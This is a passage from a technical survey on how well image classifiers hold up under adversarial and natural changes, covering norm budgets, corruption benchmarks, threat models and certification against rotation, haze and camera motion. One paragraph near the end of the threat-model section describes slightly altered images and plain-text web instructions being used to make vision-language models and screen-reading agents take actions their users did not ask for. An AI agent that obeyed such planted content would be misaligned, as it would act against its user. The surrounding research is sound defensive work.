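A developer might respond by training many networks with different seeds and keeping the one with the highest certified accuracy. To test whether the networks that do best on some images also do best on others, Le and Cao split their 100 test images into two halves and compared the networks' results. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6%, so seeds that did well on one half generally did well on the other. On the Mars pictures, it fell as low as 31.1%. With 50 images in each half, sampling error is about 7 points, as large as most of the differences between seeds, so the low correlation is weak evidence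 about whether those differences are real.

A developer can legitimately use validation images to pick the best random seed if they then verify that network on separate test images. But to claim that one training method is better than another, researchers need to train several networks with each method and report the mean and spread of the results.

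## How far pixel-level robustness carries over to real images

A robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 covers only pixel changes of up to that size. In real use, images also change because the camera moves, fog comes in, a new lens blurs the picture or somebody puts a sticker on a road sign. Training against small pixel changes improves accuracy under some of these conditions, has no effect under others and lowers it under a few.

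### Pixel distance and what a picture shows

A norm budget is based on the assumption that images with similar pixel values show the same thing, but it can exclude images that show the same thing with very different pixel values. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white vertical bar on black, 3 pixels wide and 20 tall. Moving it one pixel to the right changes 20 pixels from 1 to 0 and another 20 from 0 to 1. The digit is still clearly a 1, but the ℓ∞ change is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 change is √40 ≈ 6.3.

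A different change keeps the bar in place, dims it to 0.6, and adds a horizontal stroke of brightness 0.4 to the left of its top, 8 pixels long and 2 thick. Many people would read the result as a 7. The ℓ∞ change is 0.4, and the ℓ2 change is 0.4 × √76 ≈ 3.5. Both are smaller than for the previous change, which left the digit a 1.

Photographs have the same problem. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person but large in any of these norms for most images. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 0.05, shifting a CIFAR-10 image by one pixel gives an ℓ2 change of 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8, more than five times the usual budget. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the change is about 19. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr,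 Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that a change of the same size can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet picture.

A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is hard. If a measure always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, a classifier could correctly label any new picture by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Tramèr's team used this argument to prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself.

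### Changes that people see and the network ignores

An invariance-based adversarial example is an image altered within the perturbation budget so that its true label changes but the network's prediction does not. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained for norm robustness are more vulnerable to such images than undefended networks are. Tramèr's team then measured the effect using human labels.

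For each of 100 MNIST test digits, a program searched the training images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and picked the closest match. It then altered the test digit to resemble that match within the perturbation budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, using software that enforced the budget. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new label.

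| Edit | Successful |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| About 26 pixels changed by any amount, automated | 55% |

The usual perturbation limit for MNIST is 0.3, which researchers chose so that an altered image would still show the same digit. About a quarter of the digits edited by hand no longer did, even though the edits stayed within that limit.

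The team also tested a network by Zhang and colleagues (2019) with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automated edits at that budget, the network returned the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On the 50 edits made by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. People changed their label on 37% of the automated edits and 88% of the handmade ones (see the table), so a network that never changed its answer would agree with them at the same rates. The proof of robustness is correct, but it guarantees that the network's label stays the same across a region that includes images whose correct label is different.

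On the roughly 20 images where an edit of size 0.3 had changed people's labels, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. This is a small sample, and a network that was perfectly robust at 0.3 would also score zero, by definition, because it would give each edited image its original label. The problem may therefore be the budget rather than the training.

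Another of the team's experiments does point to adversarial training as a cause. They trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested them all on the same edited digits. Agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even networks trained at less than 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Adversarial training had made them ignore changes much larger than their training budget. Adding small rotations and shifts during training raised agreement with people, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

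The perturbation budget for MNIST is unusually large, so the effect should be weaker for photographs, though it may not be absent. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson's team found that some of the images they examined no longer matched their labels at 8/255.

### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Robustness to accidental changes is easier to test than robustness to malicious ones, because nobody has to search for the worst case. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies fixed corruptions such as noise, blur, simulated weather and JPEG compression to the ImageNet test images. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The standard benchmark has 15 corruptions at five levels of severity.

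Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an ordinary network and the adversarially trained one from Mądry's team on CIFAR-10-C. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | +29.1 |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | +23.5 |
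| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | +15.5 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | +8.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | +6.8 |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | −0.7 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | −2.0 |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | −6.9 |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | −15.2 |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | −17.7 |
| Overall | 76.3% | 80.9% | +4.6 |

Despite the overall gain, adversarial training caused large losses on some corruptions. In the heaviest fog, accuracy was 76.6% for the ordinary network and 44.2% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was about 8 points less accurate on clean images, which explains its loss on brightness but only half of its loss on fog. Adversarial training made almost no difference on motion blur and slightly hurt accuracy on defocus blur, so the common summary that it "helps with blur" is too simple.

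*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients (low frequency) to patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel (high frequency). Noise puts much of its energy into fine patterns, while fog and contrast changes mostly alter the broad ones. Yin's team added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with an ℓ2 length of 4. The ordinary network made many errors for all but the broadest patterns. The adversarially trained network withstood the fine patterns far better but was worse on the broadest. It had apparently learned to rely on broad shading, which fog disturbs.

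The same team found that this explanation is incomplete. If it were complete, training on noise with the same frequency content as fog should help in fog, but it reduced accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. A simpler mechanism may also affect low-contrast images. If contrast drops to a tenth, an edge of 60 grey levels shrinks to 6, and a network trained to keep its label whenever pixel values change by up to 8 levels has been taught to disregard differences of that size.

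Ford's team suggested using noise tests to check adversarial defences. Several published ImageNet defences that relied on masked gradients brought no improvement in Gaussian noise either, so a quick noise test would have raised doubts about them. But the test can mislead in both directions. The robust MNIST network from Mądry's team did worse than an ordinary network in Gaussian noise (78.2% against 96.9%), although its ℓ∞ robustness was real. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence that attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial robustness to common perturbations.

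File formats can also distort these comparisons. One ImageNet network in the study by Ford and colleagues was 57% accurate on the heaviest Gaussian noise when the team applied the noise in memory, but 10% accurate on the JPEG files of the same corruption published in ImageNet-C. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. ImageNet-C also contains no occlusions, shifts or rotations, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out.

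These results are all from 2019, and adversarially trained networks have improved a great deal since. *Generalist++* (2025) reports accuracies between 72.6% and 77.4% on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity for five earlier forms of adversarial training, each tried on two network designs. These figures rank the training methods, but without an ordinary network for comparison, we can't tell whether adversarial training helped. They are also averages over all the corruptions, so the weakness in fog may remain. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) gives a reason to keep testing robustness to attacks and to corruptions separately, because a feature that a tiny attack can reverse isn't necessarily fragile when the contrast changes or the file is compressed.

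### New photographs and video frames

Corruption benchmarks are made by altering the original test images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied how classifiers perform on unmodified photographs from other sources. They tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 conditions. The new images included ImageNetV2, which was collected by repeating the original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

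Ordinary networks all lost accuracy on the new photographs, but by a very predictable amount. Accuracy on the standard test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2. A network with a higher score on new images may therefore just be a better classifier, so Taori's team defined two measures:

- effective robustness is the accuracy on the new images minus what the trend predicts for an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy;
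- relative robustness is the accuracy on the new images minus that of the same network without the special training.

Suppose an ordinary network scores 75% on the standard test set and 60% on new images, and adversarial training lowers these scores to 62% and 52%. Ordinary networks that score 62% on the standard set typically score 46% on new images, so the adversarially trained network's effective robustness is +6 points. Its relative robustness is −8 points, because the original network scored 60% on new images, and it is also less accurate than the original on the standard set.

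The team found something similar for video. They scored each network on its worst frame in each set of neighbouring frames that look alike to people. On the two video datasets, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. For the ResNet-50 design, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Robustness to small pixel changes carried over to small natural changes, but the loss of standard accuracy cancelled the benefit.

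On photographs from new sources, most special training methods gave no effective robustness. The main exception was training on far more varied data, but the best networks gained only 1 to 2 points from it. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to artificial changes often transfers little or not at all to natural ones.

Robustness may well come with a smaller loss of standard accuracy now. The 2019 ImageNet network by Engstrom's team labels 63.4% of unmodified images correctly, while one of the leading robust networks today, a large vision transformer called Swin-L, reaches 79.7%. The gains in effective robustness on video could therefore now translate into higher accuracy on video, but someone would have to repeat the measurement to find out. Outside vision, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) finds a benefit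 when networks learn from recordings aimed at single birds and then classify birds in general soundscapes. It also cites earlier findings that adversarially trained networks can do better under several kinds of shift and keep their adversarial robustness in unfamiliar domains.

### Do robust networks sort pictures as people do?

One argument for adversarial training is that it brings networks closer to human vision, because attacks on robust networks tend to produce features that people recognise, and these attacks can mislead people too. If robust networks drew the line between "lion" and "golden retriever" where people do, they should also cope with unfamiliar pictures.

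In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four leading ImageNet networks, all adversarially trained at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The networks' accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget ranges from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each pair of networks, a search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator until the two networks confidently gave the picture different labels. The labels came from eight classes, such as lion, race car and container ship. Because the generator had learned from real photographs, the resulting images contained object-like shapes instead of noise.

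The search produced 1,008 such pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture. The majority view of the other nine predicted a person's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time. The four networks' predictions matched people's choices only 48.6–51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance, even for pictures on which all ten people agreed.

The four averages had to centre on the coin-toss figure of 50%, because the two networks disagree on every picture and any label a person picks matches exactly one of them. No network came out ahead, although according to the team's simulation, one with human-like category boundaries would have scored 85.5–87.9% and its rivals correspondingly less.

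In a further test that avoids this difficulty, Reznik's team ran the same pictures through 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that had not been used to make them. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, and the best agreed 73.2% of the time. People agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more often than the rest, though 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

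Every network in this comparison was robust, so the study can't show whether adversarial training moves a network towards human judgement or away from it. Earlier work by Golan and colleagues (2020) on small images suggests that it moves networks towards human judgement, since people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. The two results are compatible because adversarial training constrains a network only within a small distance of natural images, and the generated pictures lie well outside that distance. A robust network may therefore be closer to human perception than an ordinary one and still predict poorly what people would see.

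### Attackers outside the norm ball

The image changes described so far occur naturally or were made by curious researchers. Most papers on defences, however, cite security as their motivation, and Gilmer and colleagues criticise that justification. They sort attackers by which inputs they are allowed to submit and look for a realistic example of each type.

| The attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
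| a given picture with a change nobody could notice | none that they found convincing |
| a given picture, changed in any way that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| anything that doesn't look suspicious | a disguised face that has to pass both cameras and guards |
| anything that carries a required message | an advertisement in a spam image |
| anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

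The case in the first row is closest to the usual threat model. In the other cases, an attacker has no reason to stay within 8 grey levels. For example, people watching a pirated match will put up with a border around the picture.

Gilmer's team tested the robust MNIST network from Mądry's team by changing only background pixels at least a couple of pixels away from the digit, with no limit on the size of the change. Every digit stayed easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of the network.

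An attacker may succeed without changing any pixels, by submitting ordinary pictures until one gets a wrong label, which Gilmer's team call the test set attack. The defence from Mądry's team makes this attack easier. On CIFAR-10, their network misclassifies 12.9% of unmodified images, so the attack takes about 8 attempts on average, compared with about 19 against the standard network in the RobustBench table, which misclassifies 5.2%.

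Physical attacks are the best-known example of changes outside the norm ball. Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on stop signs to make classifiers misread them, and others have designed printed patches that mislead a classifier when they appear anywhere in the scene. Such an attack has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. Dreossi and colleagues set out the usual way of achieving this, which Athalye's team developed. Instead of a single picture, the attacker considers random transformations t, such as a turn or a change of lighting, and looks for the design x′ that maximises

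the average over t of log P(target label | t(x′)),

while keeping the average visible difference between t(x′) and t(x) below a limit. This is the same averaging that defeats randomised defences, applied here to the randomness of the outside world.

A pixel-level guarantee is almost no evidence of robustness to a patch. If a patch covers 5% of a 224 × 224 colour image and changes each value there by 0.5, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm about 32 times the usual ImageNet budget and an ℓ2 norm of about 43. It is small only in the number of pixels it affects, so a defence has to use a threat model that limits that number.

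Gilmer's team also doubt that the stop sign example is a good reason to study subtle attacks. A vandal can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no expertise and works on every car. Signs also blow down in storms, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing and misleading signs anyway. This is a strong argument against requiring the change to be invisible, but a weaker one against studying patches, because a sticker could cause a specific wrong reading, such as a higher speed limit, which a missing sign usually can't.

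### The case for norm budgets

The most modest defense of the usual threat model comes from Carlini and colleagues, who consider norm-bounded robustness a necessary first test but not a sufficient one. Its necessity against attackers almost follows from logic alone, since an attacker allowed to make larger changes can also make small ones. But it isn't necessary for handling accidental changes such as fog. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network has essentially no robust accuracy at 8/255, yet its accuracy in fog is nearly 18 points higher than the robust network's.

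Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer's team, dissents from part of it. He argues that errors on a standard test set matter less to an attacker than whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between networks. A developer should therefore weigh clean accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are likely to appear. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, the robust network is the better choice when

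p × (gain under attack) > (1 − p) × (loss in clean accuracy).

In the CIFAR-10 figures from the previous section, the network from Mądry's team gains 44.0 points under attack and loses 7.6 on clean images, so it has higher overall accuracy than the ordinary network if more than 15% of inputs are attacks. For the 2024 network by Bartoldson's team, the threshold is only 1.5%, or about 7% against an ordinary network with 99% clean accuracy. Better training has thus weakened the objection that robustness lowers clean accuracy too much. But the calculation assumes that attackers keep their perturbations within the size limit, and that assumption is disputed.

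The remaining reply is that norm balls are a research problem and were never meant to model criminal attacks. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would generalise. The true label of an arbitrary new picture is unknown, but a picture very close to a labelled one can be assumed to share its label, so a program can check a classifier's answers on millions of altered images without human labelling. Gilmer's team replied in 2018 that the best solutions simply optimised the chosen measure and didn't seem to carry over to other threat models.

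Later evidence supports a position between the two. Robustness carried over to changes that resemble small pixel changes, but mostly not to fog, contrast or photographs from new sources. Research on the problem has also produced attack and proof methods that can be applied to other sets of changes. But a developer who cites a norm-bounded result as evidence of security still has to explain why an attacker would stay within the bound.

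It is easier to explain why an attacker would want an unnoticeable change today than it was in 2018, because there are now vision-language models that answer questions about pictures and agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots. In controlled tests in 2025 and 2026, researchers used slightly altered images to make such systems misdescribe what they were shown or take actions the user hadn't asked for. The attacker can place the image in an advertisement or a shared document, and the user may be looking at the same screen, so it helps if nobody notices the change. Gilmer's team compared the effort required for different attacks on stop signs, and that comparison still matters here. Plain-text instructions on a web page can sometimes achieve the same result with much less effort, while resizing or compressing a screenshot can spoil a carefully computed pattern. An attacker without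 access to the model's weights also has to hope that an image made for another model will work on this one.

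## Certifying against rotations, weather and other real changes

A robustness proof can cover changes in a few meaningful parameters, such as an angle, a brightness, a haze density or a camera position, instead of a ball of pixel changes. The tester tries to prove that the label stays correct for every image these parameters can produce. A claim like "correct at every rotation from −10° to 10°" is easier to judge than a pixel bound, because an engineer may know how far a camera is likely to tilt but is unlikely to know how many grey levels each pixel might change.

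### Brightness: a line instead of a ball

The simplest example is a change in brightness, which adds the same number b to every pixel value, so the allowed images are x + b·1, where 1 is a list of ones. If |b| is at most 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, these images form a line segment with x in the middle. The smallest ℓ∞ ball around x that contains this segment has radius 0.1, and for a CIFAR-10 image it extends in 3,072 dimensions.

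For a linear classifier with weights w, the score changes by at most

0.1 × |w₁ + … + w_d| on the segment, and 0.1 × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) in the ball.

Positive and negative weights cancel in the first sum but not in the second. The CIFAR-sized classifier from the first section has f(x) = 0.5 and 3,072 weights of size 0.01. If 1,586 of them are positive and 1,486 are negative, the weights add up to 1, while their absolute values add up to 30.72.

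| Allowed changes | Largest fall in the score at 0.1 | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ ball | 3.07 | 0.016 |

The classifier is robust to the brightness change but far from robust in the ball. If all the weights had the same sign, the two rows would be identical, so the advantage depends on the network. The formulas again ignore that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

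The segment is also easier to verify in a ReLU network, because halving the range of b halves the whole set.

### Why rotations are harder

A rotation also has a single parameter, but the pixel values don't depend on it linearly. To fill in a pixel of the rotated image, software computes which point of the original moves there. That point usually lies between pixels, so the software averages the four nearest ones using bilinear interpolation, which gives each a weight of (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance).

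Suppose an image is black except for one white pixel, A, 10 columns right of the centre and one row above it. Pixel B is directly below A. As the image turns clockwise, the white dot moves from A to B and then past it.

| Angle | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 3° | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 6° | 0 | 0.90 |
| 12° | 0 | 0 |

B brightens and then darkens again, so a straight line between its values at 0° and 12° would miss the dot. A box has to cover every value each pixel takes between 0° and 6°, which is 0 to 1 for A and 0 to 0.95 for B. It therefore also contains an image where both pixels are bright and the dot appears twice, and one where both are black and the dot disappears. No rotation in this range produces either image, but a verifier that starts from the box has to prove that the label is correct for both.

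### Linear bounds on rotated images

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, which bounds each pixel from below and above by linear functions of the angle. For the lower bound it works as follows:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a sample of angles, and find the line that lies below all these values with the smallest average gap.
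2. Bound how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
3. Lower the line far enough to be valid at the angles between the samples too.

For example, suppose a pixel has the values 0.20, 0.30 and 0.34 at 0°, 0.5° and 1°. The best line below these points is 0.20 + 0.14θ. Suppose the gap, which is the pixel's value minus the line's, can't change by more than 0.4 per degree. The tester splits the range into ten equal parts and computes the gap at the middle of each. Every angle is within 0.05° of a midpoint, so the gap can't fall more than 0.02 below the smallest value found. If that value is 0.005, the gap could be as low as −0.015, so lowering the line by 0.015 ensures that it never rises above the pixel's value between 0° and 1°.

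The lines for all the pixels depend on the same angle, so a verifier can account for pixel A darkening while pixel B brightens. The lines fit better over short ranges of angles, so testers split the full range into intervals and count an image as certified only if the proof succeeds on every interval.

DeepG is precise but slow, because it solves an optimisation problem for every pixel and then refines the correction step by step. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced both parts with direct calculations that a graphics processor can run for all pixels at once. The best line must touch at least one sampled value, because a line that touches none could be raised. Their program, Super-DeepG, therefore finds the best line through each sample and keeps the best one overall. It then passes the bounds to CROWN, the linear-bound verifier. They compared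 Super-DeepG with DeepG on 100 test images per dataset.

| Dataset and change | Interval | Clean accuracy | Certified by both | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 48.4 | 1.14 |
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 210.7 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.7 | 7.58 |
| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel each way | 0.2 | 99% | 98% | 460.9 | 1.34 |

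With shorter intervals, certified accuracy matched clean accuracy for rotated MNIST digits. Part of Super-DeepG's speed-up over DeepG comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an older CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU. The 65% result for CIFAR-10 is based on only 100 images, so it has a sampling margin of about 9 percentage points.

A verifier can also tighten the bounds on each interval instead of using shorter intervals. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each pixel with several connected line segments instead of one line. On MNIST with 6° intervals, the method certified 91% of the images, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG. But it took 28.3 seconds per image, far longer than Super-DeepG took to certify 98% with 1° intervals.

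Plain boxes can also work if they are tiny and the network has the right training. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced FGV, a box-based verifier that was 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, which made it fast enough to use during training. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, FGV certified 63.2% of images for rotations of up to 10°, taking about a second per image and dividing the range of rotations into 100,000 intervals of 0.0002°. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, which lacked this training, it certified at most 23%, even with 443 seconds per image.

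Larger images are still difficult. Super-DeepG certified 18% of TinyImageNet images for rotations of up to 5°, on a network with no special training for rotations.

An attacker can use the same bounds. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies DeepG to adversarial images to prove that an attack keeps working over a range of rotations or other geometric changes.

### Smoothing over the parameter

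Randomized smoothing can also add noise to the parameter instead of the pixels. For brightness, the smoothed classifier draws many random values of b with standard deviation σ, adds each to the whole image, and returns the most frequent label. The theorem for Gaussian noise then applies in one dimension, so the label can't change while

|b| < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.1 and p_A = 0.99, this guarantees that the label stays the same for brightness changes of up to 0.23. An ℓ2 radius of 0.23 would allow a uniform change of only about 0.004 in each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image.

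The proof requires that two changes in a row combine into one change of the same kind. Brightness changes meet this requirement if pixel values can go below 0 or above 1, because adding 0.1 and then 0.05 is the same as adding 0.15. Rotations don't, because rotating an image by 5° and then by 10° interpolates twice and gives slightly different pixels from a single 15° rotation.

Linyi Li and colleagues handled both cases with transformation-specific smoothing (TSS). For rotations, they add ordinary pixel noise and certify the image at many closely spaced angles. They also bound the ℓ2 distance from any rotated image to the nearest sampled one. If every sampled image has a certified ℓ2 radius larger than that bound, the certificates together cover all the angles in between.

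Noémie Cohen and colleagues rejected smoothing because they wanted deterministic guarantees for use in aircraft.

### Haze, contrast and blur

DeepCert is a tool for changes that come from weather and optics. Pasareanu lists it in the same NASA project as DeepSafe. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe haze of density ε by replacing each pixel value x with

(1 − ε)x + εC,

where C is the colour of the haze. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single solid colour. For a given image the formula is linear in ε, so haze also produces a line segment. Paterson's team extended the verifier Marabou to check the whole segment from 0 to a chosen density.

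Contrast and blur were tested only at individual levels, without proofs. The contrast formula is 0.5 + (x − 0.5)/(1 − ε), clipped to between 0 and 1. Before clipping, it is linear in s = 1/(1 − ε), though not in ε, and two ReLUs can do the clipping, so robustness to contrast changes could probably have been proved too. Blur is harder because each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, and the weights follow a bell curve that widens as ε grows.

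The first experiments used small networks that read speed limits from German traffic signs. For each image, the team looked for the smallest ℓ∞ change and the thinnest haze that caused a wrong label. These are three of the signs they tested on two networks, 1A and 1B:

| Sign | ℓ∞, 1A | ℓ∞, 1B | Haze, 1A | Haze, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
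| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |

On signs 4 and 52, network 1B withstands larger pixel changes but less haze, so a developer who chose by ℓ∞ distance would pick the worse network for hazy roads. (The paper's text swaps the two networks for sign 52, but the two measures still rank them in opposite orders.) The equal ℓ∞ values for sign 114 are less informative, because the search seems to have stopped after narrowing the answer to about 0.002.

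The best network also depended on the amount and type of change. One convolutional network had the highest accuracy on clear images, 98.8%, but another overtook it at haze densities above about 0.7 and did better when contrast changed. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a system able to measure haze might switch networks as conditions change. They also found that haze hardly affected one class, apparently the 50 km/h signs, but this wasn't real robustness, because both convolutional networks gave that label to a picture of solid haze.

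For nearly all the images checked both ways, testing and formal verification found the same smallest haze density that caused an error. The exception was a CIFAR-10 picture of a truck, for which testing found the first error at a density of 0.365, but Marabou found one at 0.0723, where the network labelled the truck an automobile. The label was correct again by 0.18. Testing missed the earlier error because it used binary search, which assumes that once a label becomes wrong, it stays wrong at higher densities. When the search found a correct label at one density, it therefore skipped all lower densities.

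Testing densities in steps of 0.05 would also have found this error. With a single parameter, a fine grid takes little computing time and gives much stronger evidence than a grid over a ball of pixel changes could. Grids become impractical with more parameters, since 1,000 values for each of three parameters means a billion images.

### Sets learned from examples

Many real changes have no simple formula. Wong and Kolter proposed in 2020 to learn them from pairs of images, such as the same street in clear weather and in rain. They train a generator G, a network that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and returns a changed version of x. The allowed images are then

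all G(x, z) with z within a chosen distance of a central value.

Joining the generator to the classifier gives a single network whose variable input is z. An ordinary verifier can analyse this network, although it has to bound the generator as well as the classifier.

The distribution-shift benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 has this design. Kaulen and colleagues describe a generator that learned to shear MNIST digits, which slants them sideways, and passes its output to a digit classifier. The joined network takes 792 numbers, of which 784 are the pixels of a fixed digit and the other 8 are apparently z. Another network computes the centre of the ball for each digit. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved all 72 problems, with 65 proofs and 7 counterexamples. PyRAT solved 71 and NNV 54.

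The main objection to learned sets is that a proof covers only what the generator produces. If all its training pictures of rain came from daytime streets, the set may contain no headlights reflected on a wet road at night, and a proof would not cover them. A generator that produces unrealistic images is less dangerous, but it can make a proof fail on pictures no camera would ever take.

Researchers can use image pairs that the generator didn't see in training to check for real changed images that the allowed values of z don't cover. For each pair, they search those values for the generated image closest to the real changed one. Wong and Kolter also check whether typical values of z produce realistic changes. A larger range for z usually covers more real images but makes proofs harder.

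Even when a generated image closely matches the real one, the proof does not cover the real image itself. A tester could cover it by proving robustness in a small pixel ball around every generated image, with a radius at least as large as the distances found. If 1,000 randomly chosen new pairs all fall within this enlarged set, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 0.3% of similar cases. The overall claim combines a proof with a statistical estimate, and the estimate may no longer hold with a new camera or in another country.

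Coverage also matters when comparing methods. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) presents GCert, which uses a generator to represent rotated digits as a chain of line segments. On 100 MNIST images, GCert's pixel ranges were about 40% narrower than DeepG's. However, DeepG's ranges are guaranteed to contain every rotated image, while GCert's contain the images its generator produces. Some of the difference in width could come from rotated images that the generator doesn't reproduce exactly. Shears and rotations are useful for testing learned sets because a formula gives the correct transformed images for comparison.

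Formulas can also be incomplete. DeepCert models haze as equally dense everywhere, but real haze hides distant objects more than near ones. When software rotates a stored image, it fills the empty corners with black, but a tilted camera would capture more of the scene there.

### Camera motion

MetaRoom, another VNN-COMP benchmark, uses a detailed three-dimensional model of indoor scenes to calculate what a camera would see after a small movement. The camera either moves along one axis or turns around another. Small convolutional networks assign one of 20 labels to colour images of 32 × 56 pixels. For each range of movement, the benchmark gives the lowest and highest value of every pixel, and the verifier has to prove that the label holds for every image within those bounds.

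α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each solved 99 of the 100 problems, with 94 proofs and 5 counterexamples. PyRAT was credited with all 100, including 97 proofs, under the strict scoring of counterexamples. But 97 proofs and 5 counterexamples can't all be right on 100 problems, and the scoring with a small tolerance rejected two of PyRAT's proofs.

The success rate is high in large part because the movements are tiny. Kaulen and colleagues give examples of 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees in either direction. At that size, covering one centimetre of movement would take 500 separate boxes, and one degree of rotation would take 2,000. As in the rotating dot example, the boxes let each pixel vary independently, so they would quickly become too loose for longer movements.

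A generator can replace the three-dimensional model. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, which a generator produces from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and two describe the surroundings. The task is to prove that the steering output stays close to that of a simpler linear model. Six tools solved all 60 problems, but the proofs again apply to a real runway only if the generated images look like real ones.

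### Demands from aviation and driving

Aviation is a major reason for this work. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, proposed one of the VNN-COMP benchmarks. It says that developers need high-assurance verification methods to get machine learning approved by certification authorities, and that assessing robustness is a crucial step. In 2023 it published a report with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on using formal methods for this purpose. The company's benchmark uses sensor readings instead of images, but the allowed changes are similarly concrete, such as errors of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 of the readings.

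Noémie Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that find the runway during landing. Their published results are for image classifiers, and they name object detection as the next step. A detector must give an object's position as well as its label, so the property to prove is more complicated. A runway detector could keep the label "runway" throughout a rotation and still place the runway too far to one side.

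Yang and colleagues report the first verification of a driving network's robustness to geometric changes. A traffic authority would still have to decide which angles, weather conditions and camera positions such a proof must cover.
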